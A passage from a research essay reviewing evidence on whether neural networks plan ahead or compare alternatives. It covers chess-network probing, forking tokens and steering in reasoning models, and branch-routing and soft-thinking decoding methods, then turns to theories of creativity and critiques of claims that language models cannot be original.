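The results cover only hard puzzles that Leela solves, and they are weaker where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own, which is odd if the network works through the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these positions. Even if a network has a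 look-ahead mechanism, that mechanism may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports in its subtitle that "learned priors override look-ahead" in a chess network.

### Two lines of play

A network can look ahead along one line without comparing it with others, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test for comparison. Cruz (2025) studied this question in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He first extended the earlier tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's own third and fourth). Changing the hidden state at the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though hardly at all in some. The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. A probe found that move's square more often than it did in a random network, but its accuracy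 was low.

Cruz then used 609 puzzles to study alternative sequences of moves. He reports that the network takes several sequences into account, and that corrupting the squares involved in one often makes it choose another.

This is closer to the strong form of the deliberation view than anything researchers have found in a language model. If the network scores each first move by its own line of play, damaging one line should make it choose the other move. But a weaker explanation also fits. The network may have ranked the second move next best without considering what follows from it. That move would then win as soon as the first one failed, as "habit" may have done when "rabbit" was suppressed. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by improving what follows from the second move while leaving the first line alone. If the second move then overtook the first, the network must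 have taken both sets of consequences into account.

### Why text may be different

Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't support immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour looking ahead unusually strongly. Leela's training gives a specific reason for caution. The network learned from games in which an earlier version had searched through possible lines before moving, and also learned to predict whether a position would end in a win, a draw or a loss. In effect, it had to reproduce in one forward pass what a program had found by comparing many continuations. Training penalised the network for preferring a move that loses by force three turns later, however natural that move looks.

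Pretraining on text provides no signal like a win, so if writers often choose a dull ending, a well-trained model should predict the dull ending. Working out which continuation is best improves its predictions only where people also tend to write the best one, as in a proof or a working program. Reinforcement learning supplies something like a win, but a model trained that way can usually write out its reasoning before it answers, so it has less need to fit the comparison into a single forward pass.

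The architecture also helps Leela. Each square on the board has its own hidden state, and information can pass between any two squares, so information about a future move can naturally collect at the squares involved. A language model has no position for a word it hasn't written yet, so anything it computes about that word has to share a hidden state with everything else stored at earlier positions.

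Text puzzles with a single right answer are closer to chess, but the path-star task gives the goal, so a network can work backwards from it without evaluating the other arms. In chess the final position isn't given, so to find that a sacrifice works, a network has to estimate how good the resulting positions are. A writer choosing between two endings that both fit would also have to estimate how good each one is.

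## Whether alternatives are weighed in the written text instead

A model that writes out its reasoning can compare candidates in the text instead of within a single forward pass. It can write down one option, work out what follows from it, do the same for another, and then choose with both results in the text. GPT-4 failed the function puzzle described earlier when it had to answer at once, but solved it when told to try several combinations in writing. Writing them out left much less to compute in each forward pass. Once the model has written that one order gives 196 and another gives 50, it only has to look up which result matches the target.

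Whether language models weigh alternatives therefore depends partly on what counts as the process. One can deny that a forward pass compares candidates and still accept that the whole loop does, because the loop includes writing options, criticising them and going back. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) come close to this position in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, where they suggest that people usually have some plan before speaking, while language models may decide what to say as they go, unless they have something like a hidden written chain of thought to work in.

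All this is consistent with the scoring view. Even if each forward pass only scores the next token, a text that lists two options and their results will make the better one a likely next word. But the written comparison could have no effect on the answer, if the network determined it before the reasoning started. Researchers test for this by checking whether the answer is still undetermined while the model writes, and whether what it writes affects the answer.

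### Tokens that change the final answer

Bigelow and colleagues looked for *forking tokens*, single tokens where writing a likely alternative instead leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks, mostly with written reasoning. At every token of an answer, they tried each alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 completions from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question.

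They combined the results into an outcome distribution for each position $t$:

$$o_t = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{<t}) \sum_{s} p(s \mid x_{<t}, w)\, R(s)$$

Here $w$ is a possible token at that position, $s$ is a sampled completion, and $R(s)$ records which final answer $s$ reached. A statistical model then tested for positions where this distribution changed abruptly.

One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly all the probability went to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Checking only the end of the text would have missed the uncertainty at the start, when the leading answer had a probability of only about 40%.

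Abrupt changes appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of answers on the maths and knowledge tasks, and in no answers about coin flips. They appeared in only 7% of stories, even though the model had to finish each story with one of two given endings. Some changes came at odd places, as in one maths problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the model next opened a bracket or wrote "by".

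Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would get through a whole answer without sampling a token that drastically changes the outcome. They counted a change as drastic if it was at least as large as a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. The chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. These estimates may exaggerate how unstable the answers are. The formula, as written, weights each completion by its probability, even though the model had already sampled completions in proportion to their probability. A few short or very likely completions can then dominate, which would make the shifts look sharper.

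Forks show that the written text affects the outcome, but they reveal little about what the network represented beforehand. We would expect an abrupt change at "Mia" if the model had represented no answer and simply continued from the name it had written, but also if the network had represented both actresses and the decoding rule had happened to pick one. Even the bracket fits either account. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model could be considering two endings to a story, each associated with slightly different wording, so that a trivial word would determine which ending follows. On the inference view, the model then treats that word as evidence about what kind of text it is in, just as it treats "a" as evidence about the coming noun.

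Models newer than GPT-3.5 also often give different kinds of response to the same prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason in writing. Each prompt allowed two kinds of response, such as complying with a request or refusing it. Depending on the model and dataset, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both kinds in ten attempts.

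For the other prompts, they suggest that the model had effectively decided before it began to reason, but it could also have reached the same result every time by working it out, as people do when they add up a bill. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out other responses, since a response with a 5% chance would fail to appear in ten attempts about 60% of the time.

They then resampled ten completions after each sentence. In one example, the model complied in seven of ten completions when its reasoning began with "Okay" and in four of ten when it began with "Alright", a difference that chance could easily produce. Sentences that considered one of the two responses often shifted the odds between them, and this broader pattern is more believable.

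### Whether hidden states reflect the open paths

If the network tracks where its text could lead, its hidden states should predict the outcome distribution. Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this distribution from the hidden states at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely of the two outcomes with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse, so recognising a refusal the model has already written seems to differ from predicting one.

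But a reader could often guess the outcome from the text so far. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* For ten maths questions, they estimated the distribution of Llama-3.2 3B's final answers at each token and trained probes to predict it. One probe used Llama's own hidden states, and the other used those of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text. If Llama's states contained only information available in the text, both probes should do about equally well.

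At the best layers, the error was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, where zero is perfect and guessing all answers equally gives 1.53. Llama's hidden states may therefore contain some information about its likely path that isn't in the text, but most of the information was also available from Gemma's reading of the text. The difference could come partly from Llama being the larger model. The probes were also tested on held-out tokens rather than held-out questions, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar outcome distributions. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a similarly short-range advantage in 2,000 generated stories, where hidden states predicted the next event better than text-only methods did, but not later events.

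### Steering before commitment

Zur and colleagues also tested whether a model is easier to steer while several answers are still possible. They averaged Llama's hidden states over 500 attempts that ended in a particular answer, subtracted the average over 500 that didn't, and added the difference to the hidden states from a chosen token onwards. They sampled ten continuations from each starting point and measured how much more often the model gave the intended answer than without steering.

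In the main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and Llama has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75 instead. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. Llama calculated the cost correctly, but at token 114 it wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and it ended with "3% loss". Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well before this word but almost never after it. Across the tokens of this answer, steering success and the original probability of the correct answer had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

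Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. That seems plausible, but the correlation comes from just one of the four questions they examined in this part of the study. The commitment may also lie in the text rather than in the hidden states. Once the text says "loss", the steered model would have to contradict it to conclude that there was a profit. One could test this by changing only "loss" to "profit" in the text. If the answer changed too, the written word had probably determined it.

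Another problem is that the most accurate steering direction came from late in the text, when the answer had probably already appeared. Kortukov and colleagues found that features of finished answers predict future answers poorly, so a better direction might have kept working for longer.

### How early the answer is settled

Forking tokens show that the text can determine the answer, but some answers could be determined long before the model writes them. For 12 tasks, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the final answer from hidden states throughout the written reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

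In one task, the model had to say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so the answer is fixed from the start. But when the smaller model had one digit left to count, the probe was still at chance, giving the right answer a probability of 0.51. After the last digit, that probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. In a task about whether two points in a graph are connected, the answer likewise became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

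On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe often found the answer within the first few words. These early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so they seem more like initial guesses than finished solutions. When an early reading was confident enough, Xu, Yu and colleagues made Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning and answer directly. This happened on 16.2% of common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and average accuracy across all 12 tasks hardly changed. For those common-sense questions, written reasoning probably wasn't needed to choose the answer.

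A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. But both models also scored near chance on the counting and graph tasks when they had to answer without written steps, which supports the conclusion that they can't work out the answers to these tasks before writing the steps.

Models may decide what to do earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering those early hidden states in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, changed some of the decisions. One steered model used a command for setting the volume as if it would start playback. A tendency to use tools can exist before any reasoning, but the result of counting a sequence can't exist until something has counted it. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies, though later reasoning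 could still overturn an early tendency.

A model's later output can also become easier to predict as the model accumulates its own text. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Yan, Zhu and Sanborn asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 60 random guesses at people's heights. Towards the end of the sequences, hidden states explained about 80% of the variation in guesses roughly three places ahead for Llama, and nearly all of it for Qwen. They interpret this as a plan that shifts at first and then stabilises. A simpler explanation may be that the sequences became repetitive, since the models always wrote their most likely token. Either way, the text already written increasingly determined what came next, so a measurement early in a text can miss much of what determines the rest.

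### Written steps in place of internal ones

If writing out steps replaces some of a model's internal work, disrupting that internal work should reduce accuracy less when the model can write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with school maths problems. Removing the strongest Jacobian-lens directions, as in the earlier experiment, reduced accuracy much more when the model had to answer directly than when it wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

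This fits the results on digit counting, but part of the effect may come from the method. To avoid deleting words that the model was about to output, the researchers spared any word among its ten most likely next tokens. When a model writes out its steps, this exception spares each intermediate result just as the model needs to write it, but it never spares the intermediate results of a model that answers directly.

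### Whether models go back

Written reasoning lets a model return to an earlier choice, but it doesn't ensure that the model will. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition maths. Another model, with human checks, marked which steps were valid. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the text. The reasoning model usually continued from the mistake, often at length, with steps that were consistent with it.

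When the researchers restarted failed attempts from the last valid step, more than 20% of those attempts reached the right answer in at least one new continuation, so the model could have succeeded from there. It had usually been less certain than normal at the point where it went wrong, which is where comparing alternatives would have been most useful.

Zhu and colleagues added a program that compares alternative continuations. When the entropy of the output distribution (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) jumps at the start of a step, the program generates three short continuations. One follows the model's most likely tokens, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:". The program keeps the continuation in which the model was most certain on average, though certainty is a rather crude test of whether a step is right. Kortukov and colleagues similarly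 sampled several candidate sentences and used a probe to choose the one most likely to lead to a desired behaviour. Both methods generate and compare continuations, but a program outside the model controls when to branch and which continuation to keep.

### Running candidate tokens forward

*Local branch routing*, described by Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing*, compares alternatives for individual tokens. The model samples three candidates for the next token and runs each one through the network, which produces a hidden state for the text with that candidate added. A small extra network, the router, compares and scores the three states. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router samples one candidate from them. The model keeps that token, drops the others and repeats the process. In a deeper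 version, each candidate also gets three possible continuations before the router chooses. Beam search also keeps alternatives, but it ranks them by their probabilities rather than by the hidden states they produce.

Yin and colleagues first tested this on graphs in which the model had to write a path to whichever of two targets it could reach. They wrote each node's number in binary, so choosing a node took several tokens. With local branch routing, the model reached the right target 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.4% for ordinary generation. Probes recovered much more information about the target from the hidden state after the correct candidate than from the state before any candidate.

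They then trained models by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter version solved on a single attempt. MATH500 has 500 problems, and AIME 2024 is a harder set from a school competition.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, no further training | 71.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary generation, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 17.2 |
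| Mixed tokens, reinforcement learning | 78.0 | 20.6 |
| Branch routing, one token ahead | 83.1 | 23.9 |
| Branch routing, two tokens ahead | 85.6 | 28.0 |

The gains are large, but branching also uses more computation. Looking one token ahead means processing three tokens for each one written, and looking two ahead means processing nine. Some of the improvement could come from the extra processing or the added router. A router that scored each candidate separately did worse, which suggests that comparing candidates helps. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may also have contributed to the gains, because a method that reaches answers in fewer tokens would hit the limit less often.

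The gain from running the candidates suggests that the hidden state before the choice lacks some of the information the router learns from them, or doesn't hold it in a form the network can use. The network may still look ahead to some extent, since on the graphs ordinary generation was right more than nine times in ten and its hidden states contained some information about the target. Similarly, Leela's chess network can look ahead within one forward pass, yet the full program still searches through lines of play.

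Branching can also raise a model's score on problems it could already solve without branching. With 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem, the model with ordinary generation and reinforcement learning solved 93.7% at least once, compared with 96.8% for one-token branching. Most of the improvement there was in how often a single attempt succeeded. On AIME 2024 the difference was larger, 43.5% against 55.0%, so branching may have let the model solve some problems it otherwise couldn't.

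The probe results suggest why written self-correction can work. The network often has more information about a choice after reading the chosen token than before choosing it. In ordinary generation, the token is already part of the text by then, so the model can use that information only by writing a correction.

### Vectors in place of words

Ordinary generation also discards information between forward passes. If the output distribution gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the next input contains only the one that the decoding rule picked, although later positions can still read the earlier hidden states through attention. *Continuous thought* avoids picking a word by feeding the network's own hidden state back in as the next input. *Soft thinking*, a related method, feeds in a weighted average of the candidates' input vectors:

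$$\tilde{e} = \sum_v p(v)\, e_v$$

This is attractive because one vector might carry several search paths at once. In an example by Yin and colleagues, node 3 of a graph leads to nodes 11, 9 and 2, and only node 9 leads on to the target, 14. A model that writes words has to choose one of the three. If every node has its own direction in the vector space, a single vector could contain all three, and the next pass could add every node they lead to, including 14, without the model having chosen 9.

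This search would involve little weighing, because the network would not need to rank the paths. It would keep them all and check only at the end whether one had reached the target.

According to Yin and colleagues, Shibo Hao and colleagues observed in 2024 that continuous thoughts can retain several possible next steps, like a search that explores all branches at once. Later theoretical papers constructed small transformers that do this for graphs and for a problem about sums. These constructions prove that a transformer can hold several paths in one vector, but not that training will produce one that does. Yin and colleagues also mention analyses of when mixed vectors lead to parallel reasoning and when one path dominates. One of these, by Junhong Wu and colleagues, calls language models "single-threaded reasoners" in its title.

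In the graph test with binary numbers, soft thinking did worst, reaching the right target 84.5% of the time, and probes had trouble identifying which node a mixed vector stood for. But binary numbers make mixing unusually difficult. In four digits, nodes 11, 9 and 2 are 1011, 1001 and 0010. When they are mixed digit by digit, every place except the second could be 0 or 1. The mixture therefore also fits 1010, which is node 10, the target that the model can't reach. Using a separate vector for each node, as in the theoretical constructions, would avoid this confusion.

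The poor result is therefore evidence against mixing tokens that only have meaning in combination, as many word pieces do, but much weaker evidence against holding several paths in one vector. Mixed tokens gave better results than ordinary generation on the maths problems, though the extra variety they add during training could explain that. A more direct test would remove one path from a continuous thought and leave the rest intact. If the model then failed only on targets along that path, the vector must have represented it alongside the others.

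## Whether creativity requires generating and judging alternatives

A language model may predict ordinary prose well without comparing possible continuations. Many people doubt that it could write anything original that way, because they picture a poet or an inventor as someone who has many ideas and throws most of them out. If creative work requires this, a model that produces such work must generate and judge alternatives somewhere, in the network or outside it. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether it does, and some of those who think it does don't place the judging inside a single mind.

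### What theories of creativity require

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works like natural selection. A person produces variations, tests them and keeps those that work. Campbell called this *blind variation and selective retention*. Variations are blind if the person can't tell in advance which will succeed, so they needn't be random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. On this theory, an idea isn't very creative if the person thinks of it immediately and already knows it will work. Simonton notes that after half a century, psychologists still disagreed about whether the theory is right.

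Campbell's theory requires judging, but a person could test variations one at a time and stop at the first success, without ever comparing two. Different people can also do the generating and the judging, as when one scientist proposes a hypothesis and another refutes it. If a language model writes fifty poems and an editor keeps one, the model and the editor together satisfy the theory, even if every forward pass only scores possible next tokens.

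One could object that a model's variations aren't blind, since training has already made good continuations more likely. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, accepts that people usually have some idea of what will work, but argues that this knowledge comes from earlier trial and error. For a language model, the people who wrote and revised the training text did much of that earlier selection, so the model might write a good line at the first attempt without judging any alternatives itself.

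Ronald Finke, Thomas Ward and Steven Smith proposed a different model in 1992, in which people alternate between generating a rough idea with no definite purpose and exploring what it could mean or do. In one of Finke's experiments, people mentally combined three simple parts, such as a cone, a hook and a ring. They learned only afterwards what kind of object the result had to be, such as a toy or a piece of furniture. Many found a use for their shape that judges rated as creative. Exploring involves judging, since a person may find no good use for the idea and have to change it. But the model doesn't require comparing rival ideas, because one idea is enough. It describes a single person's thinking, although two people could also divide the generating and exploring between them.

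Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as puns and analogies do. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new corollary of a theory in physics. *Transformational* creativity changes the style or rules themselves. Boden's definition of creative ideas doesn't specify how someone arrives at them. Someone has to judge whether an idea is valuable, but that can be an audience, and the creator needn't have considered any alternative.

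Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, uses Boden's definition of creative products and draws on animal research to explain the process behind them. Some ravens can haul up food on a long string at the first attempt, by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on it. Researchers who call this insight think the bird simulated the actions before it moved. On this account, insight means finding the solution without trial and error in the world, so the animal has to try out a scenario mentally, but a single scenario that works is enough.

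An animal's success doesn't prove that it simulated anything. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that her species naturally makes hooked tools, so she may have relied on an evolved routine. An original line from a language model is similarly weak evidence about how the network produced it.

### A program that tries out moves

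Halina's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its neural networks, the policy network, began its training much like a language model. It learned to predict human experts' next moves from 28.4 million board positions, and correctly predicted 56% of moves it had not seen in training. It then played millions of games against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against an advanced amateur program.

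In a match, AlphaGo also runs a search. It simulates games from the current position, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and returns most often to the moves that look best. The search also favours moves it has rarely tried, so it can find good moves to which the policy network assigns a low probability. AlphaGo then plays the move it has visited most. Its most famous move, move 37 in the second game against Lee, was on the fifth line from the edge, while conventional play keeps to the third and fourth. DeepMind estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human expert would have played it.

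Halina concludes that AlphaGo can try out scenarios, as insightful animals seem to, but lacks their general understanding of the world. It can't adapt to even slightly different rules of Go. Yet Halina credits it with transformational creativity within the game, because it radically changed how people understand Go.

In AlphaGo, a network that predicts moves supplies the candidates, and a search compares the positions they could lead to. Whether the system compares alternatives depends on whether we count the steps outside the forward pass, as with written reasoning in language models. AlphaGo doesn't prove that original play needs a search, since self-play could have taught the network some unconventional moves that it would play without one.

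### Art as a large number of choices

In a 2024 essay in The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang described art as "something that results from making a lot of choices". He estimated that the writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he called art a concentrated form of intention and said that generative AI dilutes that intention by turning small inputs into big outputs.

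The number of choices can't be what matters most. A decoding rule picks more than ten thousand tokens, each from a whole vocabulary, to produce a ten-thousand-word story, and Chiang presumably wouldn't count these picks because nobody intends anything by them. If intention is what matters, whether the network compares endings makes little difference to the argument, because a network that compared a hundred endings without intending anything still wouldn't be making art in his sense.

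*AI can't make art, only you can* makes a similar objection but accepts Chiang's conclusion. It argues that the meaning a human artist gives to the work is what matters, and that the choices are only the means. *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (Oliver, 2024) disagrees that the technology itself rules out good art. Oliver had also argued that models wrote poor poetry, but thinks nobody has really explained why.

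Chiang allows that an artist can take ideas from elsewhere. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* with the I Ching, an ancient Chinese divination text. Whenever he had to decide what would happen next, he threw coins and looked up the passage they indicated. Chiang's essay also mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with the image model DALL-E 2 to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. Chance or a machine supplied the variations and a person judged them, which is all that Campbell's theory requires.

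### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues that next-token prediction limits creativity. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a language model "never will".

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the reasoning. Cropley treats creativity $C$ as effectiveness $E$ times novelty $N$, each between 0 and 1. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well because it is likely, and for the same reason it isn't novel. "Growling cloud" would be novel but probably nonsense. Cropley therefore assumes that novelty falls by exactly as much as effectiveness rises:

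$$C = E \times N, \qquad N = 1 - E, \qquad \text{so} \quad C = E(1 - E)$$

An effectiveness of 0.8 gives a creativity of 0.16. Creativity peaks at 0.25, when effectiveness is 0.5. Cropley places this maximum at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity.

The ceiling comes entirely from assuming that $N = 1 - E$. Simonton treats an idea's initial probability and its usefulness as separate quantities. If novelty is one minus the probability, an idea with a probability of 0.01 and a usefulness of 0.9 would have a product of novelty and usefulness of about 0.89.

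Equating effectiveness with probability doesn't work well even for single words. Suppose a thousand words would suit a line of poetry equally well. Their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so on average each gets at most 0.001. The typical word would then score close to zero for effectiveness, even though all of them fit the line.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between people and models. A language model can assign a probability to every word of a great human poem, and by the same calculation none of those words could score above 0.25. Concluding that people can do better requires judging their work by a different standard.

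A bigger problem is that a text can be new even if all its words are likely. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, each one scores only 0.09 on Cropley's formula. But the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, about one in 50 trillion, so the model would almost never write it twice.

A long text can be unique without being creative, as most long emails are. Probability understates the originality of single words and overstates that of whole texts. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between measures of how unexpected each token is, how many phrases a text reuses from the web, and how new its grammatical patterns are. A text could score well on one measure and badly on another.

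Original work in mathematics can contain predictable words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) considers a sentence from a geometrical proof in which the next token must name a point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which one. By Cropley's formula, that token has nearly zero creativity, even though the proof might be wrong without it. If the theorem is new, the originality is in how the steps fit together.

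Fiction can work in a similar way. In a story that begins with clouds hunting birds like wolves, "growling cloud" would be a fairly likely phrase. One unlikely premise can make hundreds of later words likely, even though the story they form is new.

If novelty were the improbability of the next word, as Cropley assumes, raising the temperature should greatly increase it. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this by having a model write stories from a fixed prompt at different temperatures, and found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty. They tested one model on one task, but the result is hard to reconcile with Cropley's assumption.

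Cropley is right that unusual words alone don't make a text creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) examines a test of listing words that are as unrelated as possible. Random output can score about as well as strong language models, so the paper proposes a version in which the words also have to suit a context. Dolan also reports studies that put AI-written stories and solutions between the 40th and 50th percentile of human work. Those results may have been accurate for the models tested, but they don't show that language models can't exceed that range.

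### Measuring original output on toy tasks

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that next-token training makes some kinds of originality harder, but not impossible, to learn. They consider tasks that need what they call a *leap of thought*, where a writer must make several random decisions that fit together before writing anything. Their example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents the riddle has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, in order to find two unrelated words that it connects, "shoes" and "spies".

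They reduced this to four artificial tasks. Two are modelled on Boden's combinational creativity and use a graph that the network has to learn from examples, since the prompt doesn't contain it:

- In *Sibling Discovery*, each parent node has several children. The model writes two children of the same parent and then the parent.
- In *Triangle Discovery*, the model writes three nodes that are all connected to each other.

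The other two tasks are modelled on exploratory creativity and involve no stored graph. In *Circle Construction*, the model writes a scrambled list of connections that would form a single closed loop when rearranged. *Line Construction* is the same except that the connections form a line. A list counts as original only if it is scrambled in a new way, so using different nodes in a familiar arrangement isn't enough.

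To measure what they call algorithmic creativity, Nagarajan and colleagues generate many outputs and calculate

$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs that are valid and absent from the training data}}{\text{total number of outputs}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, and 10 are invalid and 60 copy training examples. If the other 30 consist of 10 new answers that each appear three times, the score is 0.10. Unlike most tests of creativity, this one needs no human judges, and the researchers know exactly what the model saw in training.

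The Sibling Discovery task shows why next-token training might do badly. With 10 parents of 50 children each, a model that picks the parent first only has to learn 500 links between parents and children. But in the training sequences both children come before the parent, so the model can predict the parent by looking up the one they share, the same kind of shortcut as in the path-star task. It then never learns to pick the parent in advance, and instead has to learn about 25,000 ordered pairs of siblings. With enough examples it could still succeed.

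Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with two *multi-token* methods. In *teacherless training*, which they mixed with ordinary training, the model predicts every token of the answer without seeing the correct earlier ones. *Diffusion models* start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma v1 with teacherless training raised its score nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks and substantially on the construction tasks. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size with ordinary training. Teacherless training helped the small GPT-2 much less or not at all. When models with ordinary training scored badly, it was usually because they repeated their training examples.

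These scores don't depend on judging alternatives, because every valid answer counts equally, whichever parent it uses. A model only has to settle on one parent before writing the children, which is the weak form of the deliberation view. The transformers with teacherless training also wrote their answers one token at a time, like ordinary models, so their improvement came from what they had learned and not from a different way of producing text. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, doesn't make this distinction when it presents the work as a way to make decoding less short-sighted.

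It is uncertain how far the results apply outside these tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues did not study transformational creativity, and they expect the gap to shrink with more training data. On news summaries, larger models with teacherless training produced only slightly more varied text, and not on every dataset. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan, a coauthor of the paper, again argues that many creative tasks require an implicit process of searching and planning before any output. The toy tasks make this plausible where one hidden choice constrains several tokens, but they provide less support for it in a story whose author can discover the ending while writing.

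### Adding randomness to the input

Most language models get their variety from sampling, after the forward pass has finished. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness before the forward pass, with a method they call *seed-conditioning*. During training, they put a string of random characters, the *seed*, in front of each example. At test time, they gave the model new seeds.

With seeds, the models produced varied and original answers even under greedy decoding, and longer seeds worked better. The fine-tuned Gemma model scored higher with seeds than with ordinary temperature sampling, where it produced almost no original answers because it kept repeating itself. On the discovery tasks, seeds gave the small GPT-2 an advantage only when top-k sampling limited the choice of tokens. Seeds didn't help diffusion models.

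Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed lets a network avoid keeping several ideas open at once. After "My sister works as", for example, an ordinary network has to allow for "accountant", "lawyer" and "teacher" all at once. With one seed, it could in principle select "accountant" and give "an" a probability near one, while another seed would lead to "lawyer". An ordinary forward pass can't pick a noun at random, but the seed would provide the randomness to do so.

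If this is right, weighing several continuations could make original writing harder, at least when they are equally good. But Nagarajan and colleagues call the explanation speculative, and they didn't check the hidden states for evidence of it. One could test it by checking whether a seeded model represents one parent before it writes the first child, while an unseeded model represents many.

It is also puzzling that new seeds work at all. The seeds are unrelated to the examples they precede, so a perfect predictor would ignore them. The model may learn to use them only because they help it memorise which training example comes next, but that wouldn't explain why an unfamiliar seed leads to a valid new answer.

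*Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses random strings without special training. It prompts a chatbot to write a random string, or copy one it has been given, and then use it to guide any random choice in the answer. Because these models can reason in writing before they answer, they could list several options and use the string to pick one. This method may therefore work quite differently from seed-conditioning. In both methods, the random string adds variety but contains no information about which answer is best.

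### New results and how someone selected them

Mathematical results are fairly easy to check for novelty and correctness. When OpenAI published mathematics produced by one of its models in October 2026, mathematicians could check each proof and search for earlier versions of the theorem. A valid proof of a new theorem is both novel and effective, so even one would contradict Cropley's claim that language models can't be highly original and effective at once. But it is much harder to tell how the model arrived at a proof, because the finished text doesn't show whether the network compared several approaches in a forward pass, tried them out in written reasoning, or produced many failed proofs that a person or program discarded.

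In FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, we know how the selection works. A language model writes short programs, typically on the order of a million per run. Another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in a certain eight-dimensional space with no three on a line, while the largest set known before had 496. The process is very close to Campbell's variation and selection, and most of the judging happens outside the network. The language model still matters, because random strings of code would almost never run.

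Selection of this kind needs a reliable test. A program can count points or check a formal proof, but it can't easily determine which of two theorems is more interesting or which ending suits a story. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that trying out candidates in text is an efficient way to get varied ideas, since there may be far too many possibilities to list.

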